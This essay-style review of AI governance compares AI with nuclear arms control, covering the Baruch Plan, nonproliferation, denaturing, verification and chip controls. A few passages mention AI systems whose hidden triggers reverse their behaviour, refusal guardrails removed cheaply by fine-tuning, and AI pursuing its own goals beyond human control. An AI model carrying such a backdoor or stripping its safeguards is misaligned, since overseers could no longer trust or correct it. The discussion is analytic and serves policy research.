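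Dafoe uses the Cuban Missile Crisis as his example of brinkmanship. He calls it a structural risk, meaning that the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union pushed their leaders into dangerous choices. He doesn't count it as an accident or a misuse of technology, because the weapons worked as designed and the leaders who threatened to use them were legitimate. Laboratory tests of a technology won't reveal structural risks. Dafoe thinks governments have to deal with them, and have to cooperate when the risks cross borders.

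Dafoe argues that global coordination is "almost a necessary and sufficient condition" for a good outcome with AI. Even if researchers only partly solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, he thinks a coordinated world could still use AI only where it was safe, or appoint a sensible decision-maker to judge the risks. If they solved it completely but the great powers remained rivals, each would have powerful AI that served it faithfully against the others.

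The first scenario supports only the claim that coordination is sufficient, and that claim is true almost by definition. A world that could agree on a wise decision-maker and obey the decisions would already have solved most political problems. The case that coordination is necessary rests on the second scenario, and the Cold War is awkward evidence for it because the two rivals survived without much coordination. The argument about expected harm matters here because, if Dafoe is right about the odds, they survived partly by luck, and another rivalry on the same terms could end differently.

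Dafoe also suggested that AI might make agreements easier to reach. Two parties could each put an AI representative in a sealed "box", where the two would bargain and output either a deal or a statement that they had reached none. Neither party would learn the other's secrets. He did not apply this to arms control, but it would have suited the situation in 1946, when the Americans did not want to reveal how few bombs they had. He also described an idea of the researcher Carl Shulman, in which rivals' AI systems jointly build a third that both can verify as fair, then hand decisions to it. Both ideas require each side to trust a machine, and Dafoe warned that a hidden trigger could reverse an AI system's behaviour and be very hard to find. He said people should not count on such solutions.

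### What Dafoe and his co-authors took from nuclear institutions

Dafoe wrote *International Institutions for Advanced AI* with ten others (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes four possible international bodies for AI and compares two of them with nuclear ones. One of the four, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its precedents include the IAEA and the bodies that set rules for civil aviation and against money laundering.

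The other is a Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership that would give countries access to advanced AI. Ho and colleagues compare it with international vaccine programmes, the Atomic Development Authority and the IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel for countries that cannot buy it elsewhere. The consultants of 1946 wanted the Authority both to end a race between great powers by holding a monopoly and to share benefits while keeping the dangerous parts under safe control. Dafoe's 2018 agenda drew on the first purpose, and Ho and colleagues draw on the second.

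Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring of an agreement across major geopolitical divides to be "highly difficult", though they think an agreement covering smaller rivalries may be feasible. They also note that a body for sharing general-purpose AI might spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones.

### The case for nonproliferation

Nonproliferation means stopping a dangerous capability from spreading to more states or groups. Dafoe wrote in 2018 that if a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, the leaders should arguably keep their capabilities from spreading. He treated the premise as unsettled, and cited an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the competitors are far apart.

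The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the obvious model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on restricting access to AI models, summarises its bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards. In return, the nuclear powers promise to share peaceful nuclear technology and pursue disarmament.

Emery-Xu and colleagues call their version for AI "NPT+". A few powers would keep the most advanced AI and stop it from spreading, agree among themselves on norms for its use, and compensate everyone else, for instance by giving them remote access to AI systems but not ownership. They argue that, of the multilateral options for a powerful military technology, only this one has a strong historical precedent. Great powers tend to support it because it protects their position. It also needs less intrusive inspection, because tracking goods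 across borders is easier than monitoring a rival's laboratories.

They name three weaknesses. Excluded states resent the rules, and companies in the leading states want to sell to the excluded ones. Great powers overlook violations by their friends. AI is likely to be harder to monitor than nuclear technology, though chips may be an exception.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that NPT+ works best if the incentive to take risks levels off as AI improves. A country with a secure second strike gains little from one more warhead, so the superpowers could eventually agree to reduce their numbers. If each advance in AI is still worth taking risks for, the few powers inside the club will keep racing, and NPT+ would not solve the problem that worries Dafoe most. They think it is too early to choose between NPT+, intrusive verification and an international monopoly like the one proposed in 1946.

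### The case against it

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the nonproliferation model altogether. The essay describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. It argues that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, because smugglers move chips, rivals learn to make them, and people can copy software without limit. It recommends standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications instead.

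The essay's other main argument is that even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more useful gradually as its performance improves. This argument counts less clearly against nonproliferation than AI Frontiers suggests. If AI's usefulness depends on performance, delaying a rival helps even when stopping it is impossible. The essay itself acknowledges that export controls gain time.

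In 2025, Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years, so a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later. But he said two-year-old models are much worse than the best ones, which responsible developers could use to defend against misuse of the older models. He thought publishing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was probably the largest source of proliferation, and noted that nobody can reverse publication.

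Whether delay is enough depends on the danger. It may be enough in a military rivalry, where it mostly matters who is ahead. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon stays dangerous even after better models appear, and Dafoe accepts that defending against such weapons is much harder than attacking with them.

### Open-weight models and great-power talks

Sceptics doubt that governments can stop AI from spreading, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, are evidence for their view. The best of these models are now some months behind the leading closed models, so defenders have much less than two years.

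NPT+ could itself add to the spread of AI capabilities. It offers remote access to a strong model as compensation, and anyone with that access can use the model's outputs to train another model, a technique called distillation.

Talks between the United States and China give some support to the other part of NPT+, which is norms among the leading powers. The two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This affirmation is at most a norm on Dafoe's scale. It covers only one use of AI, and neither government can easily check whether the other complies.

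## Where the comparison between nuclear technology and AI breaks down

Before drawing any lessons, Zaidi and Dafoe list seven ways in which AI differs from nuclear technology and four ways in which today's world differs from that of the 1940s. Dafoe had already named two differences in the 2018 interview. Each difference weakens only the lessons that assume the two cases are alike in that respect. For instance, private companies build most AI, so a government would find it hard to offer to give up a monopoly, as the United States did in 1946. But this doesn't affect whether frightened voters can push their leaders into a race.

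### What denaturing could and could not do

One of the two differences Dafoe named in 2018 was separability, or how cleanly people can separate dangerous uses from useful ones. The 2021 list omits it, though it probably weakens the 1946 plan as a model for AI more than anything on the list. The planners relied on denatured fuel, which governments could use in their own reactors while the Atomic Development Authority would carry out the dangerous steps. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that there would ideally be several dangerous steps to control, so that a failure at one would not be fatal.

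Denaturing relies on isotopes, which are versions of an element whose atoms differ in weight. Isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a chemist can't remove an unwanted one the way they would remove an ordinary impurity. Separating isotopes requires a plant that sorts atoms by weight.

Denaturing uranium, which means diluting its explosive uranium-235 with uranium-238, creates a real barrier to making a bomb. Most power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while bombs typically use about 90%, so nobody can make a bomb directly from that fuel. But a country with an enrichment plant can remove the uranium-238, and starting from 4% fuel takes only about a quarter of the work of starting from natural uranium. Some of the uranium-238 also turns into plutonium inside the reactor. Because plutonium is a different element, a country can separate it chemically, without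 an enrichment plant.

Denaturing achieves much less with plutonium. The natural denaturant is plutonium-240, which gives off neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and make the bomb fizzle. This makes a bomb harder to design and its yield harder to predict. But plutonium-240 can itself sustain an explosive chain reaction, so adding more of it never makes the mixture harmless. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium.

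The consultants thought denaturing would work for both elements. They knew a country could undo it but wrote, in a passage Zaidi and Dafoe quote, that doing so would take "rather complex installations". They also expected that the line between safe and dangerous activities would need "constant reconsideration".

AI has no obvious equivalent even of denatured uranium. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that people can often easily repurpose a powerful AI agent for a dangerous task. Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024) gives the example of a system that helps chemists make new drugs and could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins. Both tasks require largely the same knowledge and skill.

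Developers do try something like denaturing when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Klyman and Piliero point out that anyone who can fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) can remove these guardrails cheaply. Removing the denaturant from uranium, by contrast, takes an enrichment plant. But they go too far in thinking that even companies that keep their models closed can offer governments little assurance, because a company that holds the only copy of a model can refuse to let customers fine-tune it, or can check what they train it on. The objection is much stronger against models that anyone can download.

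### Two kinds of dual use

Klyman and Piliero also overstate how clearly peaceful and military nuclear technology can be separated. They write that enriching uranium to bomb grade and reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium have no peaceful purpose. But France reprocesses fuel for its power reactors, and the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can go on to make bomb material. The consultants of 1946 rejected simple inspection for much the same reason. If peaceful and military uses are also hard to separate in nuclear technology, something else must explain why so many countries have let nuclear inspectors in.

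Jane Vaynman, whose model of arms control with Coe explained the problem of inspection in 1946, offers an answer in an essay with Tristan Volpe. The essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. It builds on their earlier study of modern weapon technologies, which divided dual use into two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology.

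| | Few uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range ballistic missiles | Warships, military aircraft |
| **Military uses hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology | Cyber weapons, space systems, AI |

Both properties affect the trade-off between transparency and security. When military and civilian uses look alike, a rival needs more inspection to catch cheating. When the technology is widespread, each inspection reveals more about the country's other activities, so the country can safely allow less inspection. In the bottom right of the table, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", catching cheating requires more inspection than a country could accept.

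Nuclear technology falls outside the dead zone because it has few uses, so an inspector at a power plant learns little about the country's army. To find out what an AI model is for, an inspector might need to see its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it, which would reveal military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore call proposals for an IAEA for AI "fundamentally flawed" when applied to the underlying models.

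This makes Dafoe's argument more exact. Poor separability did not by itself rule out nuclear inspection, and AI is harder to inspect because it is also very widely used. AI may also move other weapons towards the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, imagine a crewless cargo ship that carries missiles and looks like any other cargo ship. They want leading states and companies to form a cartel that would give military AI systems distinct hardware or other markers. This would create separability by agreement, but like denaturing, it would work only if the marker were hard to remove or its removal were easy to detect.

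### Economic value and private ownership

In 2018, Dafoe also described an economic difference to Wiblin and Harris. He said nuclear energy was useful but not "crucially useful", whereas AI looked like a general-purpose technology that would transform every sector of the economy, as electricity had. This difference makes the Atomic Development Authority a weaker precedent. In 1946 the Authority would have taken over mines and a few government plants, and civilian nuclear power did not yet exist. An equivalent body for AI would have to take over part of an industry that much of the economy already relies on.

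Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments controlled and paid for early nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. Truman could offer to hand over American bombs because the government owned them. To make a similar offer today, a president would first need power over the companies. Zaidi and Dafoe expect companies to keep advancing the science whatever governments do, but this probably understates governments' power over companies, since governments can restrict the chips that companies need.

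The 2021 list also contrasts the secret Manhattan Project with AI, which is more public and international. This difference weakens the lesson of General Groves, whose secret estimate nobody could check. A government can learn a lot about a foreign company's AI by using its products. But Vaynman and Volpe warn in Kreps and colleagues that a visible commercial industry could also hide military work, and suspicion of such work could mislead a government as badly as secrecy did.

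### The chip supply chain

Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the barriers to developing and deploying AI were lower than for nuclear technology. This is still true of using AI, but much less so of building the most advanced systems. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the supply chain for frontier AI is more concentrated than the one for fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of governments, restricts exports of equipment with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses. Each item on its list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making advanced AI chips are each handled by only one to three companies, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea.

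Belfield adds that only about one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip, so controls could exempt nearly all computing. Training GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2, and Belfield thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030. The data centre for that training run would draw about five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Such a project would be hard to hide, and few companies could afford it. A stock of plutonium also stays useful for decades, whereas chips go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stay at the frontier by stockpiling them.

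The supplier figures for nuclear technology and AI do not measure quite the same thing. The nuclear figures cover every item on a list of industrial equipment, while the AI figures cover only "many" steps. The nuclear figures also count equipment makers rather than the plants that produce enriched uranium or plutonium, which are far fewer. Still, if a single company makes something that every advanced chip requires, governments have the kind of control that Groves sought over uranium but never had.

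Belfield assumes that better AI will continue to need much more computation. He says the case would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread training across many sites. Controls on chips also restrict only the making of a model. Sophia Hatz's review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that even advocates of chip controls acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that nuclear technology has nothing like the release of a finished model that anyone can copy.

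Belfield compares a large training run to uranium enrichment, since both are expensive steps that inspectors could watch. Inspectors would then know where to look, which is part of what the planners of 1946 wanted. But a dangerous step, as Dafoe described it in 2018, was one a country had no reason to take unless it was considering a weapon. A large training run does not fit that description, because companies have strong commercial reasons for it. Inspectors who knew that one was under way would still know little about what the model would be used to do.

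### Verification

Zaidi and Dafoe think nuclear activity is easier to verify than AI, because a country can detect another's nuclear tests and missile deployments without the other's cooperation. They also think governments can control the nuclear supply chain with less disruption to industry. The difference in verification weakens the lessons of later arms control for AI more than those of 1946, when there were no intercontinental missiles to count and a test would have revealed a Soviet bomb only after it existed. The main lesson of 1946 is that inspection could fail because it exposed too much, and this applies to AI at least as strongly.

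Supervising chips might avoid some of this exposure. Belfield describes a scheme in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an unreported training run will not answer in time, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work. A similar test could check where a chip is, because a signal takes longer to return from farther away. Belfield puts the extra delay for a chip in China instead of Europe at a few microseconds. Light takes more than twenty milliseconds to travel between the two each way, so the test should be easier than he suggests.

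In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this is close to an inspection that reveals only cheating. But it can verify only an agreement about how much computation each side uses. To verify an agreement about what AI systems may do, someone would still have to examine the systems, which brings back the dead zone.

### Whether AI's strategic value levels off

A country with a secure second strike gains little from more warheads. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious point at which more advanced AI would similarly stop being worth having. The superpowers could accept limits in 1972 partly because each already had enough weapons to deter the other, so this difference weakens the lessons of that year's Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It does not weaken those of the Baruch Plan, because neither side had a second strike in 1946.

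The political scientist James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues that nuclear weapons limit what AI can do for a country. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares past wars between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side won. He compares war between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win. Better AI makes a country stronger, but its cities remain vulnerable to nuclear attack.

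To escape this, a country would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one the rival launched. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible. A disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it. The defender could add decoys or choose hiding places at random, and no level of intelligence would let an attacker predict a random choice without the necessary information. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city.

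This claim is compatible with Dafoe's suggestion in 2018 that AI might soon find most submarines and mobile launchers, because a few surviving warheads can still destroy several cities. Fearon also accepts that weaker second strikes could lead to dangerous arms racing.

Fearon shows at most that AI's value levels off for one purpose, conquering nuclear-armed countries. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and governments also compete for wealth and influence. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, adds that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, so fear of a disarming strike could start a war even if such a strike were impossible. Fearon takes no position on AI systems that pursue their own goals, a danger that nuclear deterrence does not contain.

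### Accidents, fear and the missing Hiroshima

Zaidi and Dafoe say that AI is probably harder to make safe than a bomb or a power plant, because it can be a complex system that adapts. This is a problem for any plan modelled on the Atomic Development Authority. Giving a trustworthy body ownership of all the world's plutonium would remove most of the nuclear danger, but such a body could still lose control of the most advanced AI even if it owned all of it.

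They also say that people can easily see the danger of a nuclear weapon, while the accident risks of AI can seem subtle, theoretical or fantastic. Governments negotiated over atomic bombs after the world had seen what the bombs did to two cities, but there may be no such warning with AI. Both differences weaken the lesson that radical proposals can become official policy, since fear of the bomb and exhaustion after a world war made those proposals possible. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, similarly says that Hiroshima, pictures of hydrogen bomb tests and the Chernobyl accident created a public fear of nuclear technology that fear of AI might never match.

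Polls in 2026 show widespread public alarm about AI even though there has been no visible catastrophe, so people evidently do not need an event like Hiroshima to become worried. They may still need one to agree on a remedy, but even Hiroshima did not persuade most Americans to support control of the bomb through the Security Council.

Two of the historical differences make AI look easier to govern. Zaidi and Dafoe thought that the great powers of 2021 knew more about each other than those of 1946 did, and that their interests conflicted less. The second judgement has become harder to defend since October 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips, mainly to hold back China. Belfield cites a "new Cold War" as one reason an international AI agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China.

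### What other critics add

Hatz engages with Zaidi and Dafoe more directly than the other wider critics do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including theirs, and cites Zaidi and Dafoe on the prominence of private actors in AI and the limits of a single case. Hatz answers the critics by arguing that an analogy can be useful even where the two things differ. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, warn against plans that failed, show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss.

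This is a good reason to study the Baruch Plan but a weaker reason to copy it. Hatz selected works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so the review shows how researchers use the analogy but not whether it leads them to better policies. Historical precedent can also make a proposal respectable, but it does so as easily for bad proposals as for good ones.

Klyman and Piliero do not mention Dafoe. They list ten features that AI has and nuclear weapons lack. Three years earlier, Zaidi and Dafoe had conceded about six of them: wide usefulness, decentralised development, openness, private leadership, advantages that do not level off and the absence of mass deaths so far. Klyman and Piliero add a proposal to limit what countries do with AI instead of who has it, as the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited dangerous manoeuvres without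 limiting ships. Such rules avoid the problem of separability, though someone still has to detect violations. The two writers also draw on nuclear history, suggesting that rivals share safety technology as the Americans shared the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

Fearon does not cite Dafoe, and he disputes the claim that AI will overturn nuclear deterrence, not whether the 1940s can teach anything about governing AI. Vaynman and Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, cite as support a 2023 paper by Dafoe and Jeffrey Ding that compares AI with electricity. Dafoe has thus helped develop the main rival to the nuclear analogy. The AI Frontiers essay that rejects nonproliferation as a model makes some of the same objections about the spread of chips and software.

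Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that the right model depends on the kind of AI. Nuclear governance suits AI that poses grave risks, takes great resources to build and depends on physical things that governments can monitor. Encryption is the cautionary case, because the United States tried to restrict its export but could not stop people from sharing algorithms and software.

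Taken with Belfield's figures, this suggests that one AI system can resemble both technologies at different times. Training the system requires scarce chips in a large building, so the comparison with enrichment is reasonable during that stage. Once someone publishes the finished model, it is software, and controlling it is much more like controlling encryption.
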